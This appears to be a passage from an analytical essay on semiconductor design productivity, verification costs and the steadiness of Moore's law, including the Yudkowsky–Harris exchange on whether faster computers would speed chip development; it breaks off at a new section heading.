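The usual figures for it come from the Semiconductor Industry Association's *The National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (1997), in which the American chip industry set out what it would need over the next 15 years. Transistors per leading-edge chip had been growing by 58% a year, and output per designer, for processors, by 21%. If engineers have to design every transistor, the staff needed for one chip grows each year by a factor of

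1.58 / 1.21 ≈ 1.31

A gap that grows 31% a year doubles every 2.6 years and grows about 14-fold in ten. If a chip took 100 engineers to design in 1997, its 2007 successor would take about 1,400. The consensus of the roadmap's working group was that "a crisis is approaching". The group thought that teams of more than 250 to 300 people were already becoming inefficient, and at this growth rate a team of 100 would pass 300 in about four years.

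### Where the figures came from

The roadmap doesn't derive either growth rate or cite data for them, and they seem to have been expert judgement. William Spencer, then head of the industry research consortium SEMATECH, showed a chart from March 1996 with rates of roughly 60% and 20%. *Engines of Progress* (Spencer and Seitz, 1997) describes the growing gap as the consensus of a group of design experts from industry, government and universities. The 58% rate is also almost exactly a quadrupling every three years, the pace the 1997 roadmap gives for memory chips, so someone may have converted a rule of thumb into an annual rate.

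Better data would have been hard to get. Howard (1998), in *Design and test*, called the roadmap's measures of design "still rudimentary" and noted that many companies were reluctant to share their design costs or times.

The size of the gap depends heavily on these rates. Foster (2013), in *Why the design productivity gap never happened*, recounts the same warning with rates of about 40% and 20%. At those rates, the gap grows by 17% a year and is less than 5-fold after ten years. Since 40% is close to the long-run pace of Moore's law, the 14-fold estimate is probably too high.

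Transistors per engineer is also a poor measure of productivity. One small edit to the code can widen a counter from 8 bits to 64, which increases its transistor count about eightfold. Numetrics' *Productivity White Paper*, from a company that sold productivity measurements, reports little correlation between a chip's transistor count and the effort needed to design it. A chip made up mostly of analog circuits, which handle continuously varying signals, typically takes far more work to design than a digital chip with the same number of transistors.

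### Why the tools fell behind

The roadmap's international successor, known as ITRS, attributed the gap partly to the industry investing far more in manufacturing technology than in design technology (*International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Design*, 2001).

Manufacturing runs into physical limits, while design tools face a different obstacle. They rely on approximate methods for problems such as placement, and a method that works well on one design may do badly on another.

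Meanwhile, each transistor became harder to design with. As wires moved closer together, signals in one began to disturb signals in its neighbours, and as transistors shrank, they varied more from one to the next. Earlier designers could ignore these effects. A team in 2001 therefore had more transistors to arrange and more to calculate about each one.

### How the industry coped

Foster, the chief verification scientist at the toolmaker Siemens EDA, argues that the industry never felt the effects of the predicted gap. Larger teams are part of the explanation. *The rise and fall of productivity* (Collett, 2010) reports that design teams had been growing steadily, and that productivity was rising in absolute terms but falling relative to design complexity.

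Companies also designed less of each chip from scratch. They bought ready-made blocks, such as processor cores and memory controllers, or reused blocks from their own earlier chips. Under the 1997 roadmap's targets, reuse would rise from 40% of a design in 1997 to 90% in 2012, cutting the new part from 60% to 10%. If reused blocks took no work to include, this would cut design work sixfold. Over those 15 years, a gap growing by 31% a year would reach 55-fold, so reuse would still leave a 9-fold shortfall. A gap growing by 17% a year would reach only 10-fold, and reuse would cover most of it.

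Filling a chip with memory takes even less design work. A common type uses six transistors to store a bit, so engineers can design one cell, copy it about a million times, and get six million transistors. ITRS calculated in 2001 how a shortage of designers would push chips toward more memory. If productivity rises by 42% per manufacturing generation while the number of transistors doubles, the share of the chip that a team of fixed size can design from scratch shrinks by 29% each generation. If new logic starts as half of the chip, it falls to 9% after five generations, and memory and reused blocks fill the rest.

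Higher-level descriptions also helped, since one line of RTL code could stand for dozens or hundreds of gates. Some teams later described whole systems before deciding which parts would be hardware and which software.

### What the tools delivered

The best available measure of these advances is a cost model that ITRS introduced in 2001. It estimates the cost of designing a chip for a portable device, with and without the advances in design technology since 1993. ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2011 Edition Design* (2011) gives later figures, which count advances up to 2009.

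| | 2001 | 2011 | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost with the advances | $15.1 million | $25.7 million | 1.7-fold |
| Cost without them | $342 million | $7,708 million | 23-fold |
| Saving | 23-fold | 300-fold | 13-fold |

These costs cover hardware only. Software closely tied to the hardware brings the 2011 total to $39.8 million.

A 300-fold saving in 16 years is equivalent to productivity growth of about 43% a year. Recent compilers, by comparison, have made programs only 1% to 2% faster each year, although program speed and design cost are very different measures. The 1997 roadmap's productivity growth of 21% a year would have produced only a 21-fold gain over the same 16 years. Some of the difference between the model and the roadmap may be because the roadmap's figure was for processors, while the model describes a portable device's chip, which can consist largely of reused blocks.

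The advances in the model are also broader than better software. The 2001 edition names seven, some of which were still to come:

- in-house placement and routing
- the "tall thin engineer", who takes a block all the way from code to layout
- reuse of small blocks
- reuse of large blocks
- integrated implementation tools
- automated test programs
- system-level design

At least three of these are mainly changes in how people work.

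Without the advances, companies would have built something simpler rather than spend $7.7 billion on a chip for a portable device, so I would not read the 300 as money saved. The estimate also rests on little data. After an industry conference in 2011, Design & Reuse's *DAC 2011* (2011) reported complaints that the widely shown cost chart used data from one company and covered a single design.

### Why checking grows faster than designing

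The work of designing two blocks of a chip is the sum of the work on each, but their possible states multiply. If each block can be in 1,000 states, the pair can be in as many as a million combinations. The number of pairs that could interact also grows faster than the number of blocks, from 45 pairs with ten blocks to 190 with twenty.

Reuse makes this imbalance worse. Purchasing a block saves engineers the work of designing it, but they still have to check that it works with everything around it. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) describes chips in which every block is correct and the software boots in emulation, yet the finished product fails because of how the parts interact under real conditions.

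Automation has also helped more with designing than with checking. If a project needs 50 weeks of each and new tools make designing five times as fast, the project still takes 60 weeks, and checking now accounts for 83% of it. Equivalence checking doesn't help when the code itself isn't what people wanted, and people also change their minds. In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, Frank Schirrmeister of the toolmaker Synopsys says that 70% of respins, in which a company has to revise a chip and manufacture it again, involve design errors caused by changes in the specification.

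The 1997 roadmap estimated that verification, the industry's term for checking a design, took between a third and a half of design time. By 2001, according to ITRS, verification engineers outnumbered designers two to one on microprocessor teams. The longest data series comes from surveys that Wilson Research Group conducts for Siemens EDA, which sells verification tools. SemiWiki reports that in these surveys the number of design engineers rose by 50% between 2014 and 2022, while the number of verification engineers rose by 144%, making the two groups equal in size. The designers also said they spent about half their time on verification, which would mean that verification took about three-quarters of all engineering time.

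The latest survey, Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), instead estimates that verification takes roughly half of project time. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, since one measures people's effort and the other the project's schedule. Foster has cautioned on a Siemens blog that no single question captures how much effort goes into verification.

### Chips that work the first time

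The surveys also measure first-silicon success, the share of projects whose first chips back from the factory were good enough for production. The rate was historically around 30%, according to Semiconductor Engineering. It then fell to 24%, and to 14% in the 2024 survey. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports 5%.

The decline is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) explains that recruitment for the survey changed in 2024, so the drop from 24% to 14% may partly reflect who answered. The 2024 and 2026 surveys recruited participants the same way, but the 2026 sample of 320 people working on non-programmable chips included especially many from processor and AI accelerator projects, which are among the hardest.

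Schirrmeister says some large chipmakers expect respins and plan for as many as four. Matt Graham of Cadence, another toolmaker, says some companies have gone from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year without hiring enough people to match. Some of the fall may therefore come from companies attempting more chips, not just harder ones.

The success rate before the fall is better evidence about the tools. It stayed in roughly the same range for most of two decades, while designs grew enormously and verification tools and methods improved a great deal. The improvements were large enough to keep up with the growth in designs, but not to raise the success rate. AI has not yet reversed the recent decline. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of participants report using AI beyond pilot projects, though only 9.0% have integrated it broadly.

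### What a new chip costs to design

The most widely quoted estimates of what it costs to design a chip in each manufacturing generation come from the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS). Generations have names such as "5 nm", which once referred to the size of a feature on the chip but are now mostly labels. ETNews' *Increase in costs for smaller micro-processes* gives the IBS figures down to 3 nm, and Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* gives the latest ones.

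| Generation | Estimated design cost |
| --- | --- |
| 28 nm | $40 million |
| 7 nm | $217 million |
| 5 nm | $416 million |
| 3 nm | $590 million |
| 2 nm | $725 million |

The figure for 28 nm, which was new in 2011, is very close to the ITRS estimate of $39.8 million for that year. The cost rises 18-fold from 28 nm to 2 nm.

ETNews notes that these estimates show the maximum cost. The $725 million is for a fairly large chip, and TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag* says it assumes a company with no existing design blocks to reuse. Few companies able to afford such a project would have none. About $314 million of the total is for software and $154 million is for verification, which leaves $257 million for everything else.

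Critics have said for years that such figures are too high. In 2014, when projections for the most advanced chips reached $300 million, Design & Reuse's *How Much Will That Chip Cost?* found that actual costs were generally much lower. A 2018 IBS chart put the design cost of a 5 nm chip at $542.2 million, 30% more than the figure in the table. Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost* objects that only two or three such chips would be in production if that were true. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* agrees that chip design is expensive but says it costs far less than some widely circulated charts show.

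I think the rise in cost is believable, but the amounts are not typical. A company that reuses most of its blocks and software could pay a small fraction of $725 million, but it would still pay more than it did for the equivalent chip at 28 nm.

### Where the gains went

In the ITRS model, ten years of advances cut the cost of a given design 13-fold. In 2011, a company could have designed a 2001-style chip for about $1.2 million. Companies instead designed chips that would have cost 23 times as much as the 2001 chip using the old methods, so their design costs rose. Design did not become obviously quicker either, as the 2001 and 2011 editions both put the time for design and verification at "months or years".

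So harder designs used up the gains from better tools. This doesn't mean that the loop strength was 1, because the designs changed along with the tools. In the growth equation, the help from tools (a) was substantial, but the growing difficulty (b) was greater. Even if faster chips had caused the entire 13-fold gain, they would not have offset a 23-fold increase in difficulty. Companies had to make up the rest by spending more.

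Faster chips account for only part of that improvement. The 1997 roadmap projected that productivity would improve mainly through better computers, algorithms and design methods. Only the better computers come directly from the hardware loop. People had to devise the algorithms and methods, and a faster processor does little to help a company decide to buy a memory controller instead of designing one.

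Andrew Kahng of the University of California, San Diego, argued in *Design Technology Productivity in the DSM Era* that the people who develop design tools were the bottleneck, and that closing the gap in chip design required closing a gap in their productivity too. Gains in their productivity could have compounded, since each would have brought the next tools sooner.

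## Why did Moore's law run at a steady rate and not accelerate?

Chip designers had far better tools in 2011 than in 2001, and faster computers to run them on. If that help had outweighed the growing difficulty of the work, each doubling of transistor counts should have taken less time than the one before. Instead, counts doubled about every two years for half a century.

### The record

In 1965 Moore expected the yearly doubling "to continue, if not to increase" in the short term (reprinted in the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Moore's Law proposed (Gordon E. Moore)*). The next ten years brought nine doublings instead of the projected ten, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips*.

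The rate later fell. Some of the early growth came from what Moore called "circuit and device cleverness", which included packing components closer together. Moore (1975) lowered his growth forecast because he thought cleverness could add only another factor of four, or two doublings.

The number of transistors per chip has grown at a fairly steady rate since 1971. It doubled every 2.05 years on average from Intel's 4004 in 1971 to the Pentium 4 in 2000, which had 42 million transistors according to the essay *Slowing Moore's Law*. From the Pentium 4 to NVIDIA's Rubin in 2026, it doubled every 1.9 years, or every 2.1 years if only one of Rubin's two pieces of silicon is counted, so the slight acceleration depends on counting both. Each piece is also much larger than a Pentium 4, so the number of transistors per square millimetre grew more slowly than the number per chip. In 2010 the industry's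 roadmap, ITRS, forecast a doubling only every three years after 2013, according to Wikipedia (2015).

The cost of computing has a longer and less steady history. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2001) estimates that efficiency rose perhaps tenfold in the century before World War II, or about 2% a year. From 1940 to 2001, computer power grew by an average of 55% a year. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus 2007) puts the total gain since manual calculation at between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion times, depending on the standard used. Growth was faster than average in the 1980s and 1990s, for which *Trends in the cost of computing* (AI Impacts) gives a tenfold improvement every four years, or 78% a year. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton 2023) found that the cost of computation has fallen more slowly since the mid-2010s, though still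 rapidly.

One long series accelerates twice. The first acceleration came around World War II, when engineers were replacing mechanical calculators with electronic machines. Computers can't have caused it by helping to design computers, because hardly any existed. The second acceleration has a physical explanation.

### Dennard scaling

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described how to shrink transistors without making chips run hotter. The power that a transistor uses for switching is proportional to

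C · V² · f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to raise the voltage by a given amount), V is the voltage and f is the number of times it switches per second.

Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor to 0.7 of its old size and lower the voltage V by the same factor. The capacitance C falls to 0.7 of its old value and V² to 0.49, while the shorter distances let the frequency f rise by a factor of 1.4. Power is proportional to CV²f, so each transistor uses about half as much. Twice as many fit in the same area, so the chip produces the same heat but does 2.8 times as much switching.

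One such step every two years raises switching capacity by 67% a year, while transistor counts alone grow by 41%. If chip prices stay the same, that accounts for most of the extra growth in the 1980s and 1990s without feedback from better computers. It also fits Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023), which reports that computing capacity doubled every 1.5 years between 1975 and 2009, or grew 59% a year.

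Dennard scaling broke down around 2005, when engineers had to stop lowering the voltage. At very low voltages, transistors don't switch off completely, and the current they leak wastes power. With the voltage fixed, a transistor shrunk to 0.7 of its size and switching 1.4 times as often uses as much power as the old one, so doubling the number of transistors doubles the heat. Even at the same clock speed, the heat rises by 40%. Clock speeds had climbed from about 5 megahertz in 1981 to 2 gigahertz in 2000, but they levelled off at around 3.5 gigahertz. Designers used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip, which helps only with work that programmers can split up.

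### More research for the same growth

Dennard scaling boosted speed but not transistor counts, so the steady growth in transistor counts needs a separate explanation. One possibility is that growing difficulty cancelled out the 18-fold rise in research effort that Bloom and colleagues found. They measured effort by adding up the research spending of about 40 chip companies and equipment makers, then dividing it by the average income of college-educated men. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired.

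A standard equation for this kind of research is

growth = θ · L^λ · S^(−β)

Its symbols have the following meanings:

- S is the level of the technology, here the number of transistors on a chip, and "growth" is its percentage growth rate.
- L is research effort.
- λ is the return on adding effort at a given moment. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.75, perhaps because people duplicate each other's work, doubling the effort raises growth by only 68%.
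- β is the rate at which further progress gets harder. If β is 0.2, every doubling of S cuts the growth rate by 13% for the same effort.
- θ is a constant that sets the scale.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call this the Jones law of motion, after Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors.

With β above zero, S^(−β) falls as chips improve. Growth can stay constant only if L^λ rises at exactly the same rate as S^β, which means that

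λ × (growth rate of L) = β × (growth rate of S)

Effort grew by 6.8% a year and density by 35%. (The 35% is a continuously compounded rate, equivalent to 41% from one year to the next.) Dividing one by the other gives

β/λ = 6.8 / 35 ≈ 0.19

The inverse, λ/β, is the returns to research effort, r. It is about 5, so density doubled about five times each time effort doubled.

We can use the same numbers to estimate what would have happened if effort had stayed at its 1971 level. With λ at 1 and β at 0.2, the next doubling would have taken 2.1 years, and each one after that 15% longer than the last. Chips would have doubled ten times by 2014, with the tenth doubling taking seven and a half years. They would have improved about a thousandfold, compared with a factor of 3 million from doubling every two years.

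The estimate depends on whose research counts.

| Research included | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | β/λ | r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted by the share of each company's patents that concern semiconductors | 8-fold | 0.14 | 7.3 |
| Baseline | 18-fold | 0.19 | 5.1 |
| All research by chip companies, with less weight on conglomerates | 26-fold | 0.22 | 4.6 |
| Intel only, weighted by patents | 347-fold | 0.39 | 2.6 |

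The Intel row is the least informative because it mostly reflects the company's growth from a start-up into a very large firm. In 1971 Intel was three years old and accounted for 0.4% of the industry's research spending.

Chips have the lowest β of any field that Bloom and colleagues studied, while β for the US economy as a whole is above 3. A given percentage improvement in chips therefore made the next one harder by much less than in the other fields. Research productivity in chips still fell quickly, because the industry raised its effort, and with it S, so fast.

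### Criticism of the effort measure

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, show how four assumptions could turn the 18-fold rise in effort into a fall:

1. Leaving out research unrelated to semiconductors reduces the rise to 8-fold.
2. Semiconductor research also covers things like solar cells and sensors. If the number of such uses doubled, the relevant rise is 4-fold.
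3. If software companies hired away the best people, the average chip researcher may have become a quarter as productive, which cancels the rest of the rise.
4. If ageing, bureaucratic companies made it twice as hard to get ideas into production, the adjusted effort halved.

Only the first step rests on data, and Bloom and colleagues had already taken it in their patent-weighted estimate. The third step matters most. Bloom and colleagues assume that pay reflects talent, so that hiring weaker researchers adds less to spending. Guzey and colleagues reply that pay varies far less than ability. In 1976 Steve Wozniak, who was about to co-found Apple, earned $25,000 as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard, only 1.2 times the average for men with a degree. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that talent in the chip industry fell. Guzey and colleagues also think it extremely unlikely that effort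 stayed constant. With only the first two steps, β/λ would be about 0.09, and growth would still have required rising effort.

The blog Nintil checked the result using only equipment makers and TSMC, which doesn't design chips. This excludes most of the research on what to do with transistors and leaves research on making them smaller. Their research spending rose 15-fold between 1995 and 2015, or about 8-fold after adjusting for wages. Because that took only 20 years, it implies a β/λ of 0.3, higher than the baseline. This check is probably the best evidence that the rise in effort was real.

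Another dispute is over what counts as one idea. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors to a chip instead of a fixed percentage, Guzey and colleagues calculate that each researcher was about 64,000 times as productive in 2014 as in 1971, because chips were gaining transistors over a million times as fast. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* similarly calls it unsurprising that adding 32 million times the original density takes more people than adding the original density once. Bloom and colleagues answer that they are measuring how hard it is to sustain exponential growth, and that ideas have no natural unit. Percentages are the right measure for explaining why Moore's law didn't accelerate, since acceleration here means a rising percentage growth rate.

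A study of the wider economy, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), found that US companies obtained more patents per dollar of research in 2017 than in 1977, including more high-quality patents. It concluded that factors other than a shortage of ideas held growth back. This is a reason not to treat research productivity as a direct count of ideas. The finding affects the result for chips less, because transistor counts measure technical progress directly, while sales per worker also depend on markets and regulation.

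### The roadmap as a target

Moore's law began as a forecast, but companies came to plan around it. The Computer History Museum calls it a "guiding principle for the industry", and Mollick (2006) quotes a description of it as "the only stable ruler" for companies in a changing environment. From the 1990s, the industry's roadmaps set a date for each future generation of chips.

A shared schedule is useful because no company can produce a new generation of chips alone. A chipmaker needs new machines for printing patterns, new light-sensitive coatings, new masks and new design software at about the same time. A supplier that finishes two years early may have nobody to sell to because the other pieces aren't ready, while one that finishes late loses orders to a rival. Companies therefore have a reason to aim for the published date and little reason to beat it.

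This would help explain why growth was so smooth, but it explains the two-year doubling time less well. Component counts had been growing exponentially for about three decades before the first national roadmap. People also changed the target when the technology changed, as Moore did in 1975 and the ITRS did in 2010. Mollick contrasts descriptions of the law as a stable measure with its actual performance. Planners probably chose a rate that looked feasible, and engineers then worked to meet it.

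### Paying for the factory

Moore's law was about cost from the start. In his 1965 paper, Moore asked how many components on a chip would make each component cheapest. Intel's *Press Kit* still describes the law as a doubling "with minimal rise in cost".

The factories, though, became much more expensive. Rock's law, named after Arthur Rock, an early investor in Intel, holds that the cost of chipmaking equipment doubles every four years. People often apply it to whole factories, sometimes with a doubling time of three years. The factory costs in *Slowing Moore's Law* rose more slowly, doubling about every five years over the whole period. A factory cost about $1.5 billion in 1998, $2 billion in 2004, $3 billion in 2007 and $5 billion in 2010, and a 2017 estimate for TSMC's next one was $20 billion.

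Factory costs also rose unevenly. *Slowing Moore's Law* quotes a 2003 article by Ross, which says that under Rock's law a factory should have cost $10 billion by then. The research firm VLSI Research put the real cost at $2 billion, the same as in the late 1990s. Meanwhile, factories had gone from processing 20 wafers an hour in the early 1990s to 40 or 50.

A company has to earn back what it spends on one generation of chips before the next makes that generation less valuable. Suppose a factory costs $10 billion and its chips command high prices for four years. The factory has to bring in $2.5 billion a year on top of running costs. If new generations came twice as often, it would have only two years and would need $5 billion a year. A company that could move faster might therefore choose not to. Revenue also limits research budgets, so research effort (L) can't grow much faster than sales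 for long. Many companies dropped out, and the number of manufacturers fell from 20 at the 130 nm generation to 5 at 22 and 20 nm.

Transistor counts kept rising even after smaller transistors stopped being cheaper, although the cost of computation fell more slowly from the mid-2010s. In 2012 a semiconductor consultant estimated that a logic gate would cost more at 20 nm than at 28 nm. If earning back the cost were all that set the pace, progress should have slowed sharply once transistors stopped getting cheaper. Some buyers were evidently willing to pay for faster or more energy-efficient chips even without that saving.

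### Work that computers don't shorten

Some of the work takes a long time no matter how fast computers are. To improve a manufacturing process, engineers change a step, run wafers through the factory and measure the resulting transistors. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps, which can take months. If each trial depends on the result of the last, a team gets only a few complete trials a year.

Chip factories also have to be built. For one called Fab 42, Intel expected to use 24,000 tons of reinforcing steel and 21,000 tons of structural steel, and to dig out 875,000 cubic yards of earth. The crane for the roof arrived in about 250 truckloads. Intel put the total at around 10.5 million hours of work.

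These delays explain why doublings never came every month, but they don't by themselves explain the steady two-year pace. Companies can overlap generations, with one team preparing a factory while another develops the next process. Each generation could also have been a bigger step. Quadrupling the number of transistors every two years would have sped up growth without shortening the cycle. So fixed delays give a steady rate only if something else limits the size of each step, such as how much finer the next printing machine can print.

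Component counts doubled nearly every year until 1975, so two years isn't a natural minimum for the doubling time either. But factories were smaller and simpler then, and delays may have grown as factories became larger and more complex.

### Telling the explanations apart

All four explanations are compatible with a straight line on a logarithmic chart, so we can't use the line to choose between them, but the data on effort do narrow the options. Effort rose at least 8-fold by every measure Bloom and colleagues tried, and growth did not speed up. Unless the more speculative adjustments are right, any help from better computers was too small to offset the growing difficulty, which means that a was smaller than b in the growth equation.

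The Jones equation can't show how large a and b each were, because it has no separate term for help from computers. Its β is really the difference b − a (taking λ as 1). A β of 0.2 fits a history in which computers gave no help and b was 0.2, but it fits equally well if a was 0.5 and b was 0.7. In the second case, progress would have been far slower if computers had stayed at their 1971 speed. Guzey and colleagues also raise this problem, noting that a modern chip factory couldn't exist without computers and asking how to account for "this self-reinforcing effect of Moore's law".

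It is also unclear whether research effort determined the growth rate or companies adjusted their effort to reach a target rate. In the Jones equation, growth tends to return to its earlier rate after a disturbance. If a breakthrough raised it from 35% to 45% a year while effort kept growing at 6.8%, S would rise above its previous trend, the remaining problems would get harder, and more than half of the extra growth would be gone within ten years. A steady rise in effort therefore leads to steady growth without anyone aiming for it. But if companies were aiming for a doubling every two years and hired as many people as that took, effort and density would have followed the same curves. A sudden change in research spending for some outside reason would help distinguish the two explanations, because density should respond if the first is right.

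Erdil and colleagues explain why better statistics won't solve this. Estimating θ, λ and β takes at least four measurements of the technology at different dates, and more if the data are noisy. When effort and technology both grow at nearly constant rates, extra measurements add little beyond the ratio of those rates. They also report that in practice, measures of research effort often don't fit the data significantly better than the assumption that effort has no effect. People reject that assumption for chips because of what they know about engineering, not because of the shape of the curve.

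The end of Dennard scaling comes closest to a natural experiment. After about 2005, the speed of a single processor improved much more slowly. If chip development had depended heavily on that speed, growth in transistor counts should have slowed soon afterwards, but there is no sharp break. This test is weak, because engineers could still spread many simulations over more machines, and research spending kept rising.

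## Would faster computers have sped up chip development?

Transistor counts can't show how much computers helped to raise them, because there is no record of the same period with slower computers to compare. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky proposed a thought experiment about how much longer Intel's engineers in 2008 would take to produce the next generation of chips if they could use only computers from 1998, and how much time they would save with computers from 2018, sealed so that they couldn't copy the technology inside.

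Yudkowsky took 18 months as the normal doubling time and guessed it would be 19 months with the old computers and 17 with the new ones. Ten years at the normal rate is nearly seven doublings, or a factor of about 100 in computing power. If a hundredfold gain speeds up progress by only 6%, the loop strength is about 1.01 per doubling. Yudkowsky reasoned that computing power was not what limited Intel's research, and that Intel probably spent little on it compared with salaries and factories. Yudkowsky had never worked at Intel, and asked people who had worked there to correct the guess.

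The economist Robin Hanson complained instead that he could not tell where Yudkowsky drew the line between loops in which extra computing power changes progress "tremendously" and those in which it has only "small fractional effects". Loop strength avoids this problem because it is a number, though someone still has to estimate it.

### A reply from inside Intel

Jed Harris, who had spent two years in Intel's process engineering group, replied in the comments that progress probably rises almost in proportion to computing power. One of his examples was the critical path, the slowest chain of gates on a chip, which limits its clock speed. Engineers find critical paths and check their fixes by simulating the physics of the circuit. With better simulations, they need smaller safety margins. They also can't simply print an old design at a smaller size, because shrinking changes which paths are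 critical.

When Yudkowsky asked for a number, Harris treated design and manufacturing separately. He said design cycles would scale "pretty closely" with computing power, so computers from ten years ahead would make them hundreds of times shorter. Developing a manufacturing process takes a lot of physical experimentation, much of which faster computers would not speed up. Harris therefore conservatively assumed that they would have no effect on it.

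Harris's answer is closer to Yudkowsky's than it looks. The manufacturing process limits how many transistors fit on a chip, so in Harris's scenario transistor counts would not rise sooner. Engineers would finish designs early but have no denser process for making them. Harris expected them to use the faster simulation to try more radical designs, such as chips without a central clock. With old computers, they would leave wider design margins, release new designs less often and move to multiple cores earlier.

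The claim about design cycles is hard to believe as it stands, because a hundredfold speed-up would cut an 18-month project to five and a half days. By Amdahl's law, if human work took up just 1% of the project, computers 100 times as fast would make the whole project only about 50 times as fast.

Harris's evidence was that design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex. This suggests that engineers needed the extra computing power to keep up, but it doesn't show that even more would have let them finish early. As Gustafson's law suggests, a team with spare computing power may run more tests and take just as long.

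### One fast computer or many slower ones

Another commenter argued that a 1998 computer could not have simulated a 2008 chip. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link many of them together, and that the cost would still be an insignificant share of its income. Harris objected that software that runs well on many processors is hard to write and even harder to change, and that few people can do it.

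Yudkowsky then asked whether Moore's law should slow down, now that single processors had stopped getting faster. Harris didn't think so, because programmers had learned to spread well-structured computations over dozens of processors, and often hundreds, with little loss of efficiency. He expected a slowdown only for changes that broke basic assumptions in the simulation software.

This answer led to another objection. If simulations could run in parallel, Intel could have bought more computers and got ahead of Moore's law, and if they couldn't, Moore's law should have faltered when processors stopped getting faster. Parallel software would have had to improve at exactly the right rate for computing to be the bottleneck while the trend stayed smooth, which would be quite a coincidence. One possible answer is that companies were aiming for a schedule and bought only enough computing to meet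 it, but then computing did not set the pace.

Intel's later figures show that both sides were partly right about parallel computing. Shesha Krishnapura, who ran Intel's design computers, said that most design programs still did one thing at a time, according to EnterpriseTech's *Inside Intel's 610K Core EDA System* (2013). When toolmakers split a logic simulation into eight parallel threads, it ran at best 2.3 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, about 65% of the work could run in parallel, and no number of threads would have made the simulation more than 2.8 times as fast.

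But Intel ran hundreds of thousands of separate simulations a day, and it could spread them over as many machines as it liked. Soon after the debate, Krishnapura, Nallapa and colleagues (2009) reported in *High Performance Computing for Silicon Design* that Intel had 65,000 servers for chip design, about 70% of its total. Each chip needed more than 100,000 simulation jobs a week for several quarters.

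More machines let a team run more tests, and faster machines also shorten the wait for each result. A shorter wait doesn't always help, though. Engineers often submitted a design in the evening and looked at the failures the next morning, so cutting a ten-hour run to five hours would have made no difference.

Companies also buy hardware emulators, which contain circuits that engineers can configure to behave like the chip they are designing, so that many gates work at once. NVIDIA uses emulators made by Cadence. By 2000 IBM had a simulation machine that ran a model 500 to 2,000 times as fast as a mainframe. If their speed doubled every 18 months, ordinary computers would have taken 13 to 16 years to reach that speed. For simulation, IBM already had something like Yudkowsky's computers from the future, but chip projects still took months or years.

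### What Intel was willing to pay for

EnterpriseTech reports that Intel kept its design servers for about four years because that gave the lowest total cost, even though it makes processors and could presumably have put the newest ones in every server. In 2013 its engineers were still using some processors from a design that was three generations old.

Intel's budget gives a rough idea of what more computing was worth. In 2013 Intel spent "several tens of millions" of dollars a year on servers for chip design, and about four times as much on design software. *IT@Intel Data Center Strategy* (Krishnapura, Achuthan and colleagues, 2025) shows how the cost of running the design computers changed from year to year, and what share went on servers. If Intel spent $50 million on servers in 2013, and software still cost four times as much as servers in 2024, the 2024 figures would be roughly as follows.

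| Cost in 2024 | Estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Servers for chip design | $105 million |
| Staff, buildings, storage and other computing costs | $190 million |
| Design software | $420 million |
| Total | $715 million |

Intel's research and development budget that year was $16.5 billion, according to edgar.tools, a site that presents company filings. Design computing and its software therefore made up about 4% of it, or between 3% and 8% if the 2013 figure was between $30 million and $90 million. Yudkowsky was right that this is small compared with the cost of people and factories. A single factory can cost as much as $20 billion.

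The 4% also gives a rough upper limit on the loop strength. Doubling its computers and software licences would have cost Intel about $715 million more. If that had made all its development more than about 4% or 5% faster, the savings in research costs would have covered the expense, even without counting earlier sales. But Intel's spending on design computers rose by only a third between 2010 and 2024, while their capacity grew 35-fold because computing became cheaper. Its managers apparently didn't expect more computing to speed up development that much.

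The true figure for design could be higher for two reasons. The $16.5 billion includes research on manufacturing, so design computing might be 8% or more of the cost of design alone. Faster processors are also worth more than extra ones, since they shorten jobs that can't be split up. Krishnapura and colleagues say that matching servers to jobs made design and validation 25 to 30% faster, but they don't explain how they measured this, and they may mean the computing jobs rather than whole projects.

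### Losing ten years of progress

Losing computing power would have slowed chip development much more than gaining it would have sped it up. Suppose an 18-month project includes one month of waiting for computers. If the computers become 100 times as fast, the wait almost disappears and the project takes about 17 months, as Yudkowsky guessed. If they become 100 times slower, the wait grows to 100 months and the project takes almost ten years.

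To keep to 19 months, Intel would have had to buy many more of the old machines. Under the same assumption about server costs, its design computers cost around $220 million to run in 2013. A hundred times that is $22 billion a year, more than Intel spent on all its research in any year from 2021 to 2025. Instead, it would have had to run far fewer simulations and design more cautiously, as Harris said.

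Ten years of progress in computing has since become less valuable for chip design. The cost of a unit of design computing at Intel fell about tenfold between 2010 and 2020. At 2010 prices, Intel's 2020 design computing would have cost around $2.8 billion, a noticeable expense but one the company could have afforded.

Single processor cores have improved even more slowly. Intel (2024) timed five kinds of design job on three successive generations of its server processors. A core from the third generation was only 1.20 times as fast as one from the first at simulating RTL code, and 1.47 times as fast at analysing power. The jobs rarely used more than 32 threads. Sealed computers from the future would therefore help less today than in 2008, unless someone rewrote the design software for them.

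### Rewriting the software for GPUs

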